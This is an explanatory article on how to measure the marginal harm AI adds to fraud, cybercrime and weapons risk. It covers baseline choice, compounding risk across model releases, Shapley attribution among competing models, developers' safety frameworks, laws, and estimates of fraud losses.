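# Measuring the Marginal Risk AI Adds to Existing Fraud, Disinformation and Weapons Harm

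## What marginal risk is and which quantity is measured

Marginal risk is the harm that an AI system adds to an existing problem. Fraud, propaganda, computer crime and attempts to build biological weapons are all older than modern AI, so counting incidents in which someone used AI does not measure AI's effect. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the system available minus the expected harm without it or under another stated comparison. AI companies and governments use this difference to decide whether a model is safe to release and which precautions it needs. It is difficult to measure because nobody can observe the world without the system.

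In an invented case, a retired bookkeeper gets an email that seems to come from her grandson, saying he is stranded abroad without his wallet, and she sends $4,000. The police trace the sender and find that a language model wrote the message. The marginal risk from the model depends on what would have happened without it.

These facts don't tell us what would have happened without AI. The scammer might have sent an old template, with the same result. He might have written the email himself, in English so poor that she deleted it. He might have sent only 50 emails that week instead of 500, and never reached her. Or she might have paid only $1,000, because she would have stopped believing a clumsier story when he asked for money a second time.

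The loss is AI-involved harm in all of these versions, because someone used AI at some step. AI-attributable harm is the narrower category of harm that would not have occurred under the baseline, which is the situation we compare with the world containing the AI system. If the old template would have worked, none of the $4,000 is attributable to AI. If she would have deleted the email or never received it, all $4,000 is. If she would have paid $1,000 anyway, $3,000 is attributable.

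Courts ask the same question in the "but for" test: would the outcome have happened without the exposure? *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) applies the test to a patient who developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after a vaccination. No one can observe the same patient unvaccinated, so the best available answer is a probability estimated from similar people. The answer may also depend on what the exposure is compared with. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) gives the example of a woman who took 80 mg of the drug Lipitor daily for three years and developed diabetes. The comparison could be with no drug or with a smaller dose. For the bookkeeper, "without AI" could mean a world with no modern AI systems (a pre-AI baseline) or a world without one particular model, where the scammer can still use the others (a post-AI baseline).

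It is often easier to estimate how many cases AI caused than to identify them. *Methodological Framework for World Health Organization Estimates of the Global Burden* makes a similar point about aflatoxin, a mould toxin that raises the risk of liver cancer. Because liver cancer has other causes, cases can be attributed to aflatoxin only statistically. In fraud, suppose 1,000 people receive AI-written scam emails and 30 of them pay, while 20 pay among 1,000 similar people who receive emails the scammers wrote themselves. AI added ten victims, but we can't tell which of the 30 they were.

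Absolute risk is the total expected harm, whatever its cause. Marginal risk is the net change in that total caused by AI. If AI leads to 15 frauds that would not otherwise have happened, and AI-based spam filters prevent 5 others, the attributable harm is 15 frauds but the marginal risk is 10.

### Expected harm as a product of three factors

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often someone sets a harmful sequence of events in motion, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. For fraud these are the volume of attempts, their success rate and the severity of each success:

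expected harm = volume × success rate × severity

Suppose ten scammers each send 1,000 emails a month. One email in 1,000 works, and each victim loses $2,000. Together, the scammers take $20,000 a month from ten victims. AI could raise any of the three factors, and the table shows the effect of raising them by half.

| Situation | Emails a month | Success rate | Loss per victim | Expected harm | Added by AI |
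|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10,000 | 0.10% | $2,000 | $20,000 | – |
| More emails | 15,000 | 0.10% | $2,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| More convincing emails | 10,000 | 0.15% | $2,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Richer victims | 10,000 | 0.10% | $3,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| All three | 15,000 | 0.15% | $3,000 | $67,500 | $47,500 |

Because the factors multiply, the three changes together add $47,500, more than the $30,000 sum of their separate effects. Uplift, the improvement in a person's or group's performance of a task that comes from access to AI, usually affects one or two of these factors. An experiment on whether AI-written emails fool more people doesn't measure how many emails scammers will send, so its result can understate the added harm. Looking at one factor alone can also overstate the harm. If the extra mail prompts email providers to tighten their filters, and the success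 rate falls to one in 1,500, then 15,000 emails produce the same ten victims as before.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues split volume again, into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, since AI can both draw in newcomers and speed up existing actors. In the example, 15,000 emails could come from 15 scammers or from ten faster ones. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and found that no single factor consistently drove the increase, which tentatively supports examining all of them. Most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts, and the researchers call the results illustrative.

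Expected harm is an average, so it can hide the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones. A one-in-50 chance each month of a single $1 million theft has the same expected harm as steady losses of $20,000 a month. Regulators sometimes treat such cases differently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the risk limit in the Dutch nuclear industry, under which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. Expected harm does not reflect this extra aversion to disasters, so for weapons it is worth reporting probability and severity separately as well.

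### Absolute and relative increases

Koessler and colleagues also recommend stating the increase from AI in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. To use invented round numbers, if heart attacks killed a million people a year and sharks killed ten, the first rise would mean 50,000 more deaths and the second would mean half a death.

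Percentages mislead most when the starting point is small. A new type of scam that goes from two cases to 20 has grown by 900% but added only 18 cases, while a 2% rise in a scam with 100,000 cases adds 2,000. A small change in probability can mislead too. If AI doubles the annual chance of an attack that would kill a million people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the probability rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, but expected deaths rise by 1,000 a year. The absolute figure should therefore be in units of harm wherever anyone can estimate the harm.

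Analysts still need relative figures, because the evidence often comes in that form. An experiment may show that AI makes some task 20% more likely to succeed, and the analyst then has to apply that 20% to an estimate of existing harm. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime, including online fraud, causes about $500 billion in damage a year. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, which some AI companies treat as enough to warrant additional precautions. But the estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so even if the 20% were exact, the added damage could be anywhere from $20 billion to $200 billion.

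### The 2024 framework

The current use of "marginal risk" in AI policy comes from a dispute over open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot recall them or monitor their use. Critics feared that criminals and terrorists would benefit. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that the question was how much these models add to the risk from closed models or from older technology such as web search. They adapted a method from computer security, threat modelling, into six steps:

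1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. A lone hacker and a state-backed group work differently.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given that existing risk and those defences. A model that repeats facts about a pathogen already on Wikipedia adds little.
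5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including with AI of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws to attack, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers had long used automated tools to find software flaws, the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in doing it with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. People had also long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 such images of women. But open models let people without any skill make images of a specific person, on hardware as modest as a phone, and good defences were hard to find. AI can therefore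 add considerably to a harm even when that harm has a long history. The low rating for software flaws was based on the models and defences of early 2024, and the researchers expected such ratings to change as both developed.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies against the six steps, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. In six of the seven, the analysis was incomplete. They write that these studies are not necessarily wrong, but do not on their own show that open models had increased the risk to society. The studies also do not show that the increase was small.

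NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, adopted the idea of marginal risk in a 2024 report on open models, and most of the organisations that sent in comments agreed with the approach. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already released. It also warned that the existence of other, equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe one. By 2025, developers of the most advanced models were increasingly assessing marginal risk too, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they do not all use the same baseline.

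The six steps set out what an analyst should cover but not how to quantify the difference. Researchers have since run trials and estimated harm. For example, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly gave laboratory novices either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Lukosiute and colleagues estimated the existing damage from cybercrime.

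### Past harm, new models and safeguards

Someone who asks how much harm AI adds may want to know what share of past harm AI caused, what a new model would add, or what a safeguard would prevent. Each question needs its own estimate, because a good estimate for one can be a bad estimate for another.

In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) distinguishes questions about the causes of effects from questions about the effects of causes, and argues that the two call for different mathematics. The first kind concerns what produced an outcome that has already happened, as when a court assigns blame. The second concerns what an intervention will do. How much past fraud AI caused is a question of the first kind, while what releasing a model or adding a safeguard will do is a question of the second.

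Epidemiologists similarly distinguish attributable burden, the disease that past exposure to a hazard has caused, from avoidable burden, the future disease that reducing exposure would prevent. *Beyond Attributable Burden*, a study of household air pollution, notes that avoidable burden may be considerably smaller, either because the exposure or the disease is already declining or because the exposure's effects are delayed. Most work has nonetheless focused on attributable burden. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* describes avoidable burden as arguably more relevant to policy but much harder to estimate, because it requires a forecast.

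The same gap exists for fraud. Suppose that 1,000 frauds last year involved AI, and that 300 of them would not have happened without it. A company now plans to release a new model. Most scammers already have a model that writes good emails, so the new one would add perhaps 20 frauds a year. The 20 cannot be estimated from the 300, because it depends on what the new model can do that existing ones cannot. Evidence of that tends to arrive late. As NTIA pointed out, research on models already released provides a baseline but cannot measure in advance what a future release will add.

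The estimate for a safeguard depends on what people do when it blocks them. If the company trains its new model to refuse to write scam emails, this can prevent at most about 20 frauds, the number the model would have added, because scammers can go back to an older model. A safeguard outside the model can prevent more frauds than AI caused. For example, a rule that made banks hold every first payment to an unfamiliar account for a day might stop 400 frauds, because it would also catch scammers who write their own emails.

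## The choice of baseline: no AI, the internet or existing models

The new model in the last example added only 20 frauds because scammers already had other good models. Measured against a world without AI, it would have added many more. An analyst therefore has to choose a baseline before estimating marginal risk, and the estimate can depend as much on that choice as on the measurement.

In a hypothetical test, beginners try a difficult technical task that criminals would find useful, and 42% of them succeed with a new AI model. The table compares that result with six baselines.

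| Baseline | Success rate | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except AI, including hired help | 25% | +17 points | What does modern AI add? |
| Internet search alone | 20% | +22 points | Does the model help more than public information? |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 28% | +14 points | What has newer AI added since then? |
| The developer's previous model | 38% | +4 points | Is this release riskier than the last one? |
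| A competitor's model | 40% | +2 points | What would change if the developer held the model back? |
| A human expert | 70% | −28 points | Could the model replace an expert? |

All six differences come from the same model and the same test, so a company and a critic could correctly report differences of 2 and 22 points, respectively.

Murray and colleagues use a world without language models as their baseline. They estimate how often each step of an attack occurs and succeeds in that world, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimate the same quantities with language models available. This baseline suits fraud and computer crime, which have long records. It doesn't apply directly to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those have no counterpart without AI.

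Internet search is an easier baseline to set up in an experiment, since researchers can give one group a search engine and another group a search engine plus a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours this kind of comparison with standard tools. It rejects comparison with every other available model, because some widely available models already lack sufficient safeguards. But a search-only baseline leaves out other help, such as a hired programmer, so it can exaggerate what AI adds for a group with money. Search engines also now show AI-written answers, which experimenters have to block.

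A fixed baseline year has the advantage of not changing, but the world in 2023 was different from what today's world would be without newer AI. Suppose that fraud cost $100 million in 2023 and costs $150 million now, and that faster payment systems alone would have raised it to $130 million. Newer AI then added $20 million, but a simple comparison with 2023 would attribute $50 million to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly noted in a 2025 report on AI companies' safety rules that threats change over time, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. A 2023 baseline also includes the chatbots of 2023, so the comparison leaves out any harm those models added.

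Comparing a model with its predecessor is a good way to find sudden jumps. GovAI cites the British government's AI institute, which tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier one in 2024. But if the predecessor was already dangerous, a small difference is not reassuring.

Comparing a model with a human expert, as researchers also do for phishing emails, can mislead because most criminals have no expert to consult. A model that does much worse than an expert can still add a lot of harm if the criminal would otherwise work alone. The comparison is most informative when a shortage of experts limits the harm, as it may for some weapons.

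When an organisation replaces one of its own processes with AI, the natural baseline is the old process. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for such cases, where the correct answers needed to score either system are often missing. For example, a bank that replaces its fraud checkers with a model may never learn how many frauds the checkers missed.

### Small increases that add up

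*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates pre-AI baselines, such as the technology of 2023, from post-AI baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they meant. They worry mainly that, under post-AI baselines, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

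The arithmetic is that of compound interest. Suppose that a type of scam costs $100 million a year without AI, and that each new model raises the cost by 10% over the level just before its release. The first model brings the cost to $110 million and the second to $121 million. After ten releases it is

$100 million × 1.1¹⁰ = $259 million

The risk has grown by a factor of 2.59. A rule that allows each model to add up to 10% to the existing risk would permit all ten models. A rule that caps the total increase at 50% over the pre-AI level would block the fifth model, because it would bring the cost to $161 million.

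Stating the limit in dollars does not solve the problem, because ten releases that each add $10 million would still double an original cost of $100 million. Five companies that each release two models a year would make those ten releases in a year. A developer whose new model would add 21%, and so fail the 10% test, could also release it in two stages that add 10% each.

The limits of measurement make this problem worse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* advises developers to look at least for "substantial" increases in marginal risk, and defines substantial as greater than detectable. If a test can only detect increases of 15% or more, it will miss all ten of the 10% increases when each model is compared with the one before it. The same test would easily detect the combined increase of 159% over a pre-AI baseline. In practice, harm may not keep growing at a steady rate, but a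 developer who only compares each model with the previous one would not find out whether it does.

### Dividing the harm among similar models

Post-AI baselines cause another problem when several models can do the same job. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, A and B, and scammers need only one of them. Losses are $10 million a year without either model and $16 million with A, B or both.

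If companies A and B each include the other's model in their baseline, each finds that its own model adds nothing, because scammers would use the other one instead. Each company is right about what would happen if it alone withdrew its model. But the two models together add $6 million, while the two estimates add up to zero.

Courts have faced this problem in asbestos cases. GovAI describes a worker exposed at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. Some courts nevertheless hold every company liable, and so drop the "but for" test when several parties contributed to the harm.

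One way to divide the $6 million is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the models arrive one at a time, and record how much harm each adds on arrival. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

share of a model = average, over all orders, of (harm once it has arrived − harm just before)

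Two models can arrive in two orders. Model A adds $6 million if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its share is the average, $3 million. Model B's share is the same. The shares always add up to the total.

The method also works for unequal models. Suppose a third model, C, is better than the others and would add $9 million on its own. Scammers use the best model they can get, so the three together also add $9 million. The table shows what each adds, in millions of dollars.

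| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** | **5** |

Three figures for C are now defensible: $9 million compared with no AI, $3 million compared with a baseline that includes A and B, and $5 million as its share of the total.

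The Shapley value is useful for sharing out responsibility but is a poor guide to whether a company should withdraw a model. Withdrawing C would prevent only $3 million in losses, because scammers would go back to A or B. The shares also depend on how many models there are. If another company released a copy of A, A's share would fall from $2 million to $1.5 million, even though A had not changed.

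Models can also be more dangerous in combination, because one may be good at a step where the other is weak. Suppose A and B would each add $1 million alone but $6 million together. Each adds $5 million when the other is in the baseline, so the two estimates add up to $10 million, more than the true total of $6 million. The Shapley value again gives each $3 million.

### What the companies have written

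By October 2025, 13 AI developers had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions those capabilities call for. A GovAI review that month found that at least six of the 13 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly, though the details differ a good deal.

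OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but left out most of these conditions. Also in 2025, OpenAI compared its open-weight model gpt-oss with existing open models and found that it might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier.

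In August 2026, OpenAI said that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But the company was still applying it on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision, under which it may adjust its recommended level of security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. It also argues that some precautions do much less good unless the whole industry takes them.

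Meta's February 2025 framework goes furthest in defining a model's risk relative to other models. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this definition has the problem described above with models A and B. If either model could enable an attack, neither is essential, so neither reaches the threshold. GovAI notes that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

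Microsoft compares its models with currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. Amazon's baseline is publicly available research and existing tools such as internet search, and it may or may not include other AI models.

Anthropic has changed its position most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. As an exception, it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding only a small amount of risk.

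In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. The version in force is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. It contains two baselines:

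- To decide whether a model could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- To decide whether to go ahead with a model, Anthropic may also argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose. It calls this "marginal risk analysis".

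Anthropic attaches conditions to the second use. If it judges that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on this argument, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution is small.

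These conditions would make a growing total risk easier to notice, but they do not cap it. Under the policy, if all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will also delay its own development until it matches them.

### What the laws imply

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency for advanced AI, comes close to a pre-AI baseline for information. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that a model provides if it is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook or website that contains the same facts, but not to a competitor's chatbot.

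The exclusion covers only information, but much of what a model offers may be other kinds of help, such as finding the mistake in a failed experiment. For that help, the legal test is whether the model materially contributed to the harm, and the law specifies no baseline.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". That wording, too, requires a causal link but doesn't specify a baseline. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

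The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats security (protecting a model from theft) differently from safety (limiting what it does for its users). GovAI reads the code as allowing developers to take open models into account when they decide how much security a model needs. This makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. GovAI finds it less clear whether developers may use competitors as a baseline for safety.

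Companies have begun to write separate documents for these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### The dispute over competitors' models

The argument for counting competitors' models is that strict safeguards on one model may prevent very little harm. If company A blocks scammers and B does not, the scammers switch to B, and losses stay at $16 million. A still pays for the safeguards, and its model may refuse reasonable requests from some honest customers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a developer may not be able to keep to a fixed historical standard when others ignore it. Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful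 ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Critics doubt that a company can know enough about its competitors to make the comparison. It would have to establish what a competitor's model can do, how good that model's safeguards are, and whether weakening its own safeguards would raise the total risk. GovAI points out that companies struggle to establish what even their own models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model definitely needed them. A competitor's safeguards are even harder to assess, since companies keep some of them secret. A company that would save money by weakening its own safeguards also has an incentive to conclude that its competitor's are weak.

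OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation partly answers the objection. Companies have also sometimes tested each other's models. The objection is weakest for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them, and users can remove many of their safeguards. That is a reason to allow comparisons with open models and to be much stricter about comparisons with closed ones.

Another objection is that many risks grow with the number of people who use a model. If a chatbot gives one user in a million advice that leads to serious injury, 100 million users means 100 injuries. If a second company releases a chatbot with the same injury rate and attracts 100 million new users, there will be another 100. The total would stay the same only if the second company took all its users from the first. The risk of losing control of a model can add up in a similar way. In GovAI's example, one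 model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, so the chance that at least one of two independent models does is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%.

Even for deliberate misuse, which defenders of the comparison can say is their main concern, an equally capable model elsewhere doesn't guarantee that the added risk is zero. A criminal needs only one good model, but has to know about it and be able to use it, and an open model may need expensive hardware or technical skill. Suppose 100 scammers want AI help, and only 60 of them can find and run model B. If model A drops its safeguards, the other 40 get help they would not otherwise have had. The comparison works best for capable, well-informed attackers, who would find B anyway.

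The objection that I find hardest to dismiss is about standards across the industry.

If each company bases its safeguards on those of its competitors, the least careful company sets the level for all of them. Koessler and colleagues warn that including the systems competitors are expected to build in the baseline could be even worse, since each company might behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

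OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer keeps companies that follow the same rule from weakening their safeguards in response to one another. However, a single company that doesn't follow it can still lead the others to weaken theirs. Suppose that companies A and B both follow the rule and block 90% of attempts at misuse. Neither can use the other to justify blocking less. Then company C, which follows no such rule, releases an equally capable model that blocks 20%. If A and B judge that the overall risk would hardly change, both could go down to 25% and still be more protective than C.

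GovAI contrasts this with other industries. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. An airline would be very unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights. Biosecurity is a closer parallel to the companies' argument, since one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

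Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. They do not ask developers to give up post-AI baselines. A simple first step would be to publish the increase in risk over both the previous model and a world without AI. For the last of the ten models in the earlier example, a developer would report increases of 10% and 159%, respectively.

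## How much harm exists already, and how much of it involves AI

To turn a percentage increase into dollars or deaths, an analyst needs to know how much harm there is already. For fraud and computer crime, analysts usually multiply the number of people or businesses at risk by the share who become victims in a year and by the average loss. If 2% of a country's 50 million adults lose $1,000 each, the total is $1 billion. Population figures are reliable, but the victim rate and average loss are hard to measure.

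Complaints to the police or other agencies leave out fraud victims who never report their losses. A random survey of the population can reach those victims, but only a few respondents will have lost money, so one or two very large losses can dominate the average. Some researchers instead trace payments into criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, which misses payments made any other way.

### The estimate of $500 billion a year

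Lukosiute and colleagues compared 27 estimates of cybercrime damage, including 20 they calculated from other organisations' data. Existing figures ranged from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. The highest, $22.5 trillion, came from a 2018 model by the research organisation RAND and would amount to about 22% of the world economy. RAND took about 900 recorded incidents, most of them unusually costly, and applied the losses to whole industries as if every business had suffered such an incident. Lukosiute and colleagues treat the result as a theoretical maximum.

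Another common method starts from complaints to the FBI, which came to $16.6 billion in 2024. If victims report a tenth of their losses, and the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one, global losses are

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 = $631 billion

If victims report 90% of their losses, the same method gives only $70 billion. Nobody knows the true reporting rate, so the researchers built an estimate from three other sources.

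For businesses, the researchers used a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% had experienced a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files. The worst incident cost the affected firms £8,260 on average, or $726 when averaged across every business in the survey. The survey asked firms only about the cost of their worst incident, so the researchers made a judgement and tripled the figure to allow for others. They then multiplied it by Britain's 1.4 million employers and scaled it up to include the public sector and then the rest of the world. This gave close to $180 billion, which they rounded to $200 billion.

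For individuals, they used a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who had lost an average of $49 each to six types of crime. They adjusted this for inflation, other types of crime and the rest of the world, and got about another $200 billion. The third source was market research on cybersecurity spending, which put the global total at about $200 billion. The researchers assumed that half paid for cleaning up after attacks, which they had already counted, and added the other $100 billion as the cost of prevention.

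The three parts add up to the $500 billion a year cited earlier (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). The total leaves out stolen trade secrets, lost trust in online services and the distress of victims.

The figure for individuals is uncertain because it depends on an assumption about how much of all cybercrime against individuals the six surveyed crimes represent. The report lists this share as 14% for 2024, but its calculation uses 30%, the share in 2019. Using 14% would put individuals' losses at about $440 billion a year and raise the total by $240 billion, to about $740 billion, which is still inside the confidence interval.

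The size of the total determines how large an increase from AI would have to be to matter. The middle column of the table shows the increases that Lukosiute and colleagues calculate from their central estimate, and the columns on either side show the same for the two ends of their interval.

| Damage added by AI | If the total is $100 billion | If the total is $500 billion | If the total is $1 trillion |
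|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

These percentages apply to the total, a fifth of which is spending on prevention. If AI raised losses and clean-up costs by 20% but businesses spent no more on prevention, the added damage would be $80 billion instead of $100 billion.

### Four American totals for 2025

The United States has better data than most countries, yet published totals for fraud losses in 2025 differ by a factor of nine. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives $20.9 billion in losses, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, received reports of about $16 billion in losses. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimated $68 billion from a survey, and the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026)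 put the "true" cost at $148 billion.

| Source | Total for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | $16 billion | Fraud reported by consumers |
| FBI | $20.9 billion | Internet crime reported by individuals and businesses |
| Gallup | $68 billion | Scams that adults described in a survey, reported or not |
| Consumer Federation of America | $148 billion | The FBI total multiplied by 7.1 |

The FBI's total is higher than the FTC's partly because it includes more crimes against businesses. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into paying the wrong account, accounts for $3 billion of the FBI's total. The two totals can't be added because the same loss can appear in both. The FTC gathers reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

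Gallup questioned 5,173 adults in January and February 2026. It found that 5.8% had personally lost money to a scam in 2025, and that they had lost an average of $4,371. With about 267 million adults in the country, the total is

0.058 × 267 million × $4,371 = $68 billion

Gallup's survey includes many losses that the agencies don't know about, because only 13% of the scams people described had been reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. But Gallup's definition is narrower than the FBI's. It leaves out businesses and children, and it excludes identity theft and card fraud unless someone tricked the victim personally. Respondents also described only the most costly scam in their household, so Gallup says the total was "at least" $68 billion.

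But the average loss is calculated from only about 300 people. Half of the scams in the survey cost $500 or less, while a few cost tens of thousands. One more person in the sample with a $500,000 loss would have raised the average by almost $1,700 and the national total by about $26 billion. Gallup's 95% confidence interval is therefore wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion.

The Consumer Federation of America multiplied the FBI's total by 7.1 rather than running its own survey. The multiplier comes from a 2017 government survey, which found that about 14% of fraud victims report to law enforcement (1 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7.1). The federation calls this conservative because some studies have found reporting rates of 4% or 5%.

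However, the 14% is a share of victims, and the federation applies it to dollars. That works only if victims who report lose as much on average as those who don't. Gallup found that people report large losses more often. Federal authorities received reports of 3% of scams under $125, compared with 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 900 people lose $500 each and 100 people lose $20,000 each, for a true total of $2.45 million. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second report their losses, there are 140 reports from 1,000 victims, or 14%. The reported losses are $1,045,000, and multiplying them by 7.1 gives $7.4 million, three times the true total. Another error lowers the estimate, because a victim who tells only the local police counts towards the 14% but may not appear in the FBI's data.

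ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* instead gives a range: the agency estimates that people aged 60 and over actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion that year, or about four to 34 times the reported losses, depending on the assumptions. For losses to individuals, Gallup's figure is the most useful of the four because Gallup asked people who did not report their losses as well as those who did. Anyone who uses it should quote the interval too.

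### Why an increase caused by AI is hard to detect

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that data on cybercrime damage is too incomplete and ambiguous to show gradual increases caused by AI. Uncertainty about the total damage would not by itself hide an increase. If victims reported exactly a tenth of all losses to the FBI every year, a 20% rise in losses would produce a 20% rise in reported losses, even if nobody knew that the share was a tenth.

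Reported losses can rise even when true losses don't, because the share that victims report can change. Suppose true losses stay at $100 billion, but victims report 10% of them one year and 12% the next, perhaps after a publicity campaign. Reported losses rise from $10 billion to $12 billion, just as they would if true losses had grown by 20% and victims had kept reporting 10% of them.

Repeating a survey avoids the problem of reporting, but detecting a small rise would take an enormous sample. By a rough calculation from Gallup's interval, two surveys of the same size would have to show a rise of about 90% before chance became an unlikely explanation. Detecting a rise of 20% would take about 110,000 respondents each year, and a rise of 2% would take about 11 million. A rise of 0.2% would take more than a billion, four times the number of adults in the United States.

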